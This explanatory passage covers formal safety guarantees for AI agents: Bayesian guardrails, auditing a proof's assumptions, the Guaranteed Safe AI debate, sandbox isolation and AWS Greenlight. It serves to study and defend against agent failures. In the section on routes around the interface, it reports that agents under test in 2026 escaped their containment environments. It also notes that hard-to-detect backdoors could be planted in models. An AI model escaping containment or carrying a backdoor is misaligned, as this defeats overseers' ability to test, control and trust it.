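The methods so far assess an agent before use. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) considers a guardrail that assesses each action the agent proposes. The guardrail keeps a list of theories of how the world works, each giving probabilities for future observations and for harm. Every theory starts with a *prior weight*, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation, Bayes' rule raises the weights of theories that gave it a high probability and lowers the others. The guardrail blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible gives harm too high a probability.

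This works if the true theory is on the list and stays plausible. Let *w* be its current weight, true(*z*) the probability it gives to the next observation *z*, and mix(*z*) the average probability over all theories, weighted by their current weights. After the observation, Bayes' rule multiplies *w* by true(*z*)/mix(*z*), and so it multiplies 1/*w* by mix(*z*)/true(*z*). On average, that factor is

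Σ true(*z*) · mix(*z*)/true(*z*) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the observations that the true theory allows. The expected value of 1/*w* therefore never rises, which makes it a supermartingale like the certificate for the robot in the corridor. If the prior weight of the true theory is *w*₀, the probability that its weight ever falls below δ · *w*₀ is at most δ.

Now let a theory count as plausible if its weight is at least α, for some α below δ · *w*₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is then plausible at every step, and

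true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts.

Suppose, for illustration, that *w*₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The true theory's weight then stays at or above 0.0005 with probability at least 95%, so α could be 0.0004. If the guardrail allows only actions for which every plausible theory predicts harm with probability at most 0.001, then with probability at least 95%, no allowed action ever has a true probability of harm above 0.001.

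Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound without a cut-off. To compute it, multiply each theory's current weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then divide the highest product by δ · *w*₀. With the same numbers, a theory of weight 0.2 that predicts harm with probability 0.001 gives a bound of at least 0.0002/0.0005, or 40%, which is valid but too loose to be much use here.

Unlike the sampling bounds, these results don't require independent runs or unchanging conditions. The theories can describe customers who change their behaviour and attackers who respond to the agent. But the guarantee depends entirely on the true theory having some prior weight, and on how the designer sets α without knowing the size of that weight. If a new kind of fraud fits none of the theories, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

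A very small α makes it more likely that the true theory counts as plausible, but it also lets in more false theories. Suppose a false theory predicts that any payment above 50 euros will crash the bank's system, and otherwise agrees with the true theory. Until the agent makes such a payment, no observation can favour the true theory over the false one. If the false theory's weight is above α, the guardrail will block the payment, and the shop will never get the evidence that would refute the theory.

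In 2025, Bengio and others proposed a system called Scientist AI, which could serve as a guardrail of this kind for less trusted agents. Exact Bayesian weights over a rich set of theories take far too much computation, so a neural network would have to approximate them, but the theorem covers only the exact weights. If the network underestimates the harm that a plausible theory predicts, the guardrail may allow an action it should have blocked. The guarantee would therefore also need a bound on the network's errors.

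## Checking the assumptions behind a guarantee

All the guarantees described so far are conditional. The refund wrapper never overpays if every payment goes through it, and the Bayesian guardrail works if the true theory is on its list. Anyone who relies on a guarantee has to find its conditions and check that they hold.

Four sets of traces help to sort the conditions. *W* contains every trace that can really happen, *M* every trace the model allows, *S* every trace that satisfies the formula, and *A* every trace the shop would accept. A worst-case guarantee protects the shop if

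*W* ⊆ *M* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *A*,

where ⊆ means that every member of the set on the left also belongs to the set on the right. A verifier proves only *M* ⊆ *S*. Whether *S* ⊆ *A* depends on whether somebody wrote the right formula, and whether *W* ⊆ *M* depends on whether the model leaves anything out. A probabilistic guarantee also needs the right probabilities.

An auditor can ask the six questions below in order. If the formula is wrong, for instance, examining the environment model is of little use.

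| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| 1. What property did somebody prove? | The formula, with example traces that satisfy it and break it |
| 2. For which inputs, actions and time span? | The ranges and action types in the proof, compared with the deployed software |
| 3. In which environment model? | A reason for every event the model leaves out, and a replay of real logs |
| 4. Does every effect pass through the checked interface? | A list of the agent's credentials and connections, and attempts to find others |
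| 5. What is in the trusted base? | A list of components and people, with versions and access rights |
| 6. What happens if an assumption fails? | Rehearsed failures, and a limit on losses that doesn't need the assumption |

The *trusted base* is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to hold of the deployed system.

### Whether the formula matches the rule

Suppose a customer asks the shop for 120 euros, an employee approves the request, and the agent pays 5,000. The formula "always: if *paid* > 100, then once *approval*" is still true at every step, because it doesn't include the amount approved. Neither does the written rule. The wrapper's proof is therefore correct and the formula matches the rule, but the shop has lost 4,880 euros. To prevent this, the wrapper could store a limit that starts at 100 euros, let staff raise it to a stated sum, and require that *paid* never exceeds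 it.

In that case the error was already in the written rule. Other errors arise when somebody turns a good rule into a formula. The table shows four plausible attempts to write the original refund rule as a formula.

| Formula, in words | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds 100 euros without an approval | Allows two payments of 60 euros |
| If the total exceeds 100 euros, an approval exists by the end of the run | Allows 180 euros now and an approval later |
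| If the total exceeds 100 euros, the customer has an approval on file | Allows an old approval to cover a new request |
| Without an approval, the total stays below 100 euros | Blocks a refund of exactly 100 euros |

A verifier can't detect any of these errors, because each formula is a legitimate property that some other shop might want.

Most measured error rates come from tests of complete rule systems. In the AgentSpec driving tests, for example, the rules o1 wrote prevented only five of eight violations. Such a figure reflects both mistranslations and dangers the rule writer never thought of, so it doesn't measure the rate of mistranslation alone.

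A company can measure how often its own formula disagrees with the people responsible for the rule. It might draw 300 traces, ask those people to judge each one without seeing the formula, and compare their judgments with the formula's results. If all 300 match, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 1% for traces drawn in the same way. However, most ordinary traces are easy cases, and a wrong formula usually fails on borderline ones, so the sample may miss the errors.

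Two people can find the hard cases by translating the rule separately and having a solver search for a trace that one formula allows and the other forbids. If one of them wrote the first formula in the table and the other wrote the correct one, the solver might return two payments of 60 euros. Staff then have to judge only that trace. If the solver proves that no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, but both translators may have misread the rule in the same way, especially if they are two copies of one language model. Neither method would reveal the missing amount in the 5,000-euro case unless somebody asked staff about a trace with a large payment after a small approval.

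### Inputs, actions and time span

A proof about order values between 0 and 1,000 euros doesn't apply to an order of 1,200. Either the software must reject such orders before they reach the network, or somebody has to extend the proof. The auditor can check whether the software rejects them by sending an order just outside the range to a test copy.

The actions need the same comparison. The refund wrapper's proof covers four types of action. An update could add a fifth, and the guarantee may then no longer hold without anyone noticing. To catch this, a deployment script can compare the tools on the server with the types in the proof and refuse to start the agent if they differ.

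The time span is easy to overlook because it often depends on a definition. The shop's limit applies to one refund request. If an update let the agent open requests itself, the agent could open 50 for the same order and pay 100 euros on each. The shop would lose 5,000 euros without any request violating the invariant. The auditor should ask who can start a new request, session or day, and whether the totals persist after a restart.

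### The environment model and the dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

How far a model can represent the world is the main point of dispute about a broader proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a *world model*, which is an environment model that also represents uncertainty about how the world works;
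- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

They use "safety" more broadly than in "safety property". One of their examples is a system that never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Specifying this requires formal definitions of harm and causation, which they say are not easy to formulate in general. They suggest that developers might combine several specifications or use a probability distribution over them.

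The word "guarantee" is also broad here. It can mean a proof for all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, both relative to the world model. It can also mean an estimate of such a bound that approaches the right value as computing time grows, but this convergence doesn't limit the error when the computation stops. If successive estimates of a risk are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02, the next could be 0.1. An auditor therefore has to find out which of these guarantees a "guaranteed safe" system has.

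Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release. They also consider a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without human intervention. Its record is good evidence only while traffic stays the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The paper also cites bridges as a precedent for relying on theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a strong argument for using models, but it also suggests that physical models usually make failure rare rather than impossible.

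The definition requires the world model to cover all possible future effects that matter to the specification and, if feasible, to *over-approximate* them conservatively. In the notation above, the designer enlarges *M* until it is safe to assume *W* ⊆ *M*. But a larger *M* is less likely to fit inside *S*.

Critics' first objection, that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, is fairly weak for digital interfaces, because the relevant part of the world is itself a set of formal rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company, uses logical proofs to check whether a storage area is open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). The answer depends on permission settings that software evaluates by fixed rules. Such a proof doesn't require a model of the physical environment, though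 it can still miss a bug in that software or a hardware fault.

The objection is more serious for physical systems. The closed-loop proof for the aircraft networks assumed that the intruder never turns, so a single radar record of a turning intruder shows that *W* is not inside *M*. Logs can refute a model in this way, but they can't prove that it is complete. Over-approximation can help. An engineer could let the modelled intruder turn at up to 3 degrees per second, but the new model might contain a collision that no advisory can prevent.

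Over-approximation does not work for social harm. Nobody has a model of how a reader reacts to a message, so an over-approximation would have to allow every reaction. Even "Your refund is on its way" could then lead a reader to attack a courier, so the only provably safe agent would be one that sends no messages. A narrower model would need statistical evidence about readers.

Critics also object that nobody can specify the harm precisely. But a specification can be precise when the harm depends on the amount of a payment or the address of a server. In aviation, a minimum distance between aircraft is precise and captures much of what matters for safety. Misinformation is harder to specify because a true statement can mislead out of context, and a formula about the text alone can't account for the context.

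Another objection is that nobody can measure the current state of the world well enough to start the calculation. Software can read its own database exactly, although two copies of the database may briefly differ. A vehicle's sensors have errors, but engineers can often bound those errors and verify every state within the bounds. A reader's beliefs and intentions mostly cannot be measured.

Defenders answer that critics often attack a stronger claim than the proposal needs. Showing that a DNA synthesiser could never contribute to harm would require a model of human bodies, but verifying its screening software is enough to show that it refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. This answer succeeds for the narrower property, but only by replacing a physical question with a digital one. The proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, so the case for safety then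 depends on biologists' evidence that the list is good enough.

The defenders' argument against testing is also weaker outside software. A physical model's parameters come from measurements, which may also become outdated when drivers or attackers adapt. The model still has an advantage because its assumptions are explicit, so the engineer knows what to monitor. No comparable model exists for harm through persuasion, so sampled judgements remain the best available evidence, even though they depend on the test conditions.

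### Routes around the interface

A wrapper protects the shop only if every effect passes through it, a condition called effect exclusivity in containment verification. A proof about the wrapper assumes this condition, so it can't be evidence that the condition holds.

The auditor can begin by listing everything the agent's process can reach, including network addresses, shared folders, stored passwords and other agents. For each item, somebody has to explain how the wrapper controls it or why it can't produce the forbidden effect. A password for the bank would be an obvious gap, and a shared folder could be a less obvious one if another program reads payment orders from it.

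The list contains only routes that somebody thought of, so the shop should also block all connections by default, have a separate team try to get out, and record outgoing traffic on a machine the agent can't change. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators reported that agents under test had found ways to reach systems outside the environments meant to contain them. These incidents don't refute any theorem about a correctly isolated system, but they are evidence against simply assuming that a system is isolated. Failures during evaluations are particularly worrying because isolation is meant to let people test an agent before they trust it.

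If a team spends two weeks looking for an escape route and finds none, that is limited evidence that none exists, because a more capable agent might find one. The evidence is stronger if the environment contains nothing worth reaching. A guarantee about a test environment with no real credentials and no connection to other machines depends on fewer assumptions than a guarantee about one in which software has to filter every request correctly.

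### The trusted base and failed assumptions

For the refund wrapper, the trusted base includes the verifier, the language runtime, the operating system, the payment software and the system that records approvals. It also includes everyone who can change the code or the rules. The false proofs and invalid counterexamples in the earlier competition results are a reason to have a second program check an important proof. The auditor also needs evidence that the deployed program is the verified one. A build system can provide this by recording a digital fingerprint of the program with the proof.

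The language model is outside this base, so the shop doesn't have to check it for backdoors to enforce the payment limit. This helps because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, somebody could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Even a model with a backdoor can only return one of the permitted actions.

Each remaining assumption might be false. The proof rules out a violation if all *k* assumptions hold, so a violation requires at least one of them to fail:

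Pr(violation) ≤ Pr(assumption 1 fails) + … + Pr(assumption *k* fails).

Suppose the shop estimates a 0.5% chance of an unknown payment route in a given year, a 0.3% chance of a corrupted approval record, and a 0.2% chance of a change in the bank's interface. The chance of an overpayment that year is then at most 1%. A more elaborate proof of the same wrapper wouldn't lower this bound, but better evidence about payment routes might. The three estimates are judgements, so the bound is only as reliable as they are.

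A second layer of protection helps most if it depends on different assumptions from the first. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, two redundant components that each fail with probability at most 1/*n* fail together with probability at most 1/*n*² if their failures are independent. Two independent payment checks that each fail 1% of the time would both fail once in 10,000 cases. But if both checks read the same approval database, and errors in it cause half of each check's failures, they fail together at least 0.5% of the time, which is fifty times as often.

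The shop can monitor some of its assumptions while the agent runs. After each payment, a program can compare the change in the bank balance with the change the model predicts. If they differ, *W* is not inside *M*, and the program should stop all payments. This may be too late to prevent the first loss, so a separate limit is useful. If the refund account holds only 5,000 euros and the bank allows no overdraft, the loss cannot exceed that sum until staff refill the account, even if the wrapper is completely wrong.

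### AWS Greenlight

These questions matter for commercial products such as Greenlight, which AWS announced at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. It is offered as a preview, so its details may change. According to Help Net Security, Greenlight denies an agent all tools and network destinations by default, and a company's team decides which to allow. A language model then drafts rules from documents the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning checks for conflicts between the rules and for paths to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before approving a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Approved rules go to a gateway or sandbox outside the agent, which checks every tool call and blocks those that break a rule.

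A year before Greenlight, AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced deterministic controls that operate outside the agent's code and can block its calls. Greenlight's main addition appears to be help with writing and analysing the rules.

AWS executives have described the resulting guarantee very differently. According to the South African news site ITWeb, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that mathematical proof leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and makes it impossible for an agent to violate a rule that a company has specified. An AWS director promised "100 percent enforcement" instead of 99.9 percent (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, was more cautious in an interview with the Czech publication Computertrends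 (*AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*). He said that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several, not a complete solution.

Bice's statement is the accurate one. Garman's claim about breaking a rule can be true if the rule is in a form the gateway can check, every relevant call goes through the gateway, and the gateway works. His claim about misinterpretation is true of most of the gateway, which applies a formula without interpreting English. Misinterpretation is still possible when the language model translates English into that formula.

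This matters in practice because a company may have many rules. Help Net Security reports that LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. For illustration, if a company had 3,000 rules and 2% of the formulas were wrong, it would deploy 60 wrong rules unless reviewers found them. A conflict check would catch some of these, but a wrong formula can be consistent with all the others. Rules that Greenlight infers from earlier behaviour need special care because employees or agents may have made the same mistake for years. If a team approves these drafts without reading them, it has in effect added the language model to its trusted base.

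An example from Garman's keynote, which Goldstuck describes in *AWS re:Invent*, shows how much the exact property matters. An agent has to rebook a family of four, including an infant, on the same flight. Suppose it cancels the old tickets, books three seats on the afternoon flight, and finds that the last seat has gone. The gateway can enforce the formal rule by blocking a booking for the fourth person on another flight, but the family still has three seats for four people.

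A better rule for the gateway would be

cancel the old tickets only if all four people have confirmed seats on one new flight.

This is a safety property about a call the gateway can refuse, so the gateway can enforce it from recorded bookings. It doesn't guarantee that such a flight exists or that the airline won't cancel it later.

In Bice's version of the airline rule, the agent must never leave a passenger stranded. Interviewed in *A ‘Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he compares the proof to chess, where one could "reason every possible move within that world model". He says the rule is proved if the analysis finds no move that leaves a passenger stranded. Chess is an unusually easy case because its rules define everything that can happen on the board. An airline's model would also have to include sold-out flights, storms and failed connections. If a storm cancels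 the last flight of the day, an agent that does nothing leaves the passenger stranded without breaking any rule about tool calls.

AWS also presents Greenlight as an answer to small errors that accumulate over many steps. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time at each step has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, if the errors are independent. But Greenlight can block only errors that break a rule. If half of the errors break a rule and the gateway blocks all of those, the other half still occur with probability 0.0005 per step, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is about 61%. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes AWS's claim that Greenlight's accuracy means people can trust agents "with even high-stakes tasks". That may be reasonable for a payment limit, but Greenlight's accuracy doesn't justify trusting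 an agent to choose the right customer or write a true message, unless the company has found checkable rules for those too.

A customer with a system of several agents should be cautious for now. AWS plans to support such systems, according to Help Net Security, but Peters-Gill and colleagues showed with their protected agents that separate guarantees don't automatically combine. Even with a single agent, the customer has to find out whether a rule can refer to earlier calls, which the shop's limit on the total paid has to do.

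The default ban on connections is good evidence on the audit's fourth question, as long as the agent runs behind the gateway or in the sandbox. The guarantee would not cover an old copy of the agent that still has its own password for the reservation system. Before relying on Greenlight, a company should try the forbidden calls from every place where its agents run. It should also disconnect the gateway in a test and see whether the calls stop or go through unchecked.
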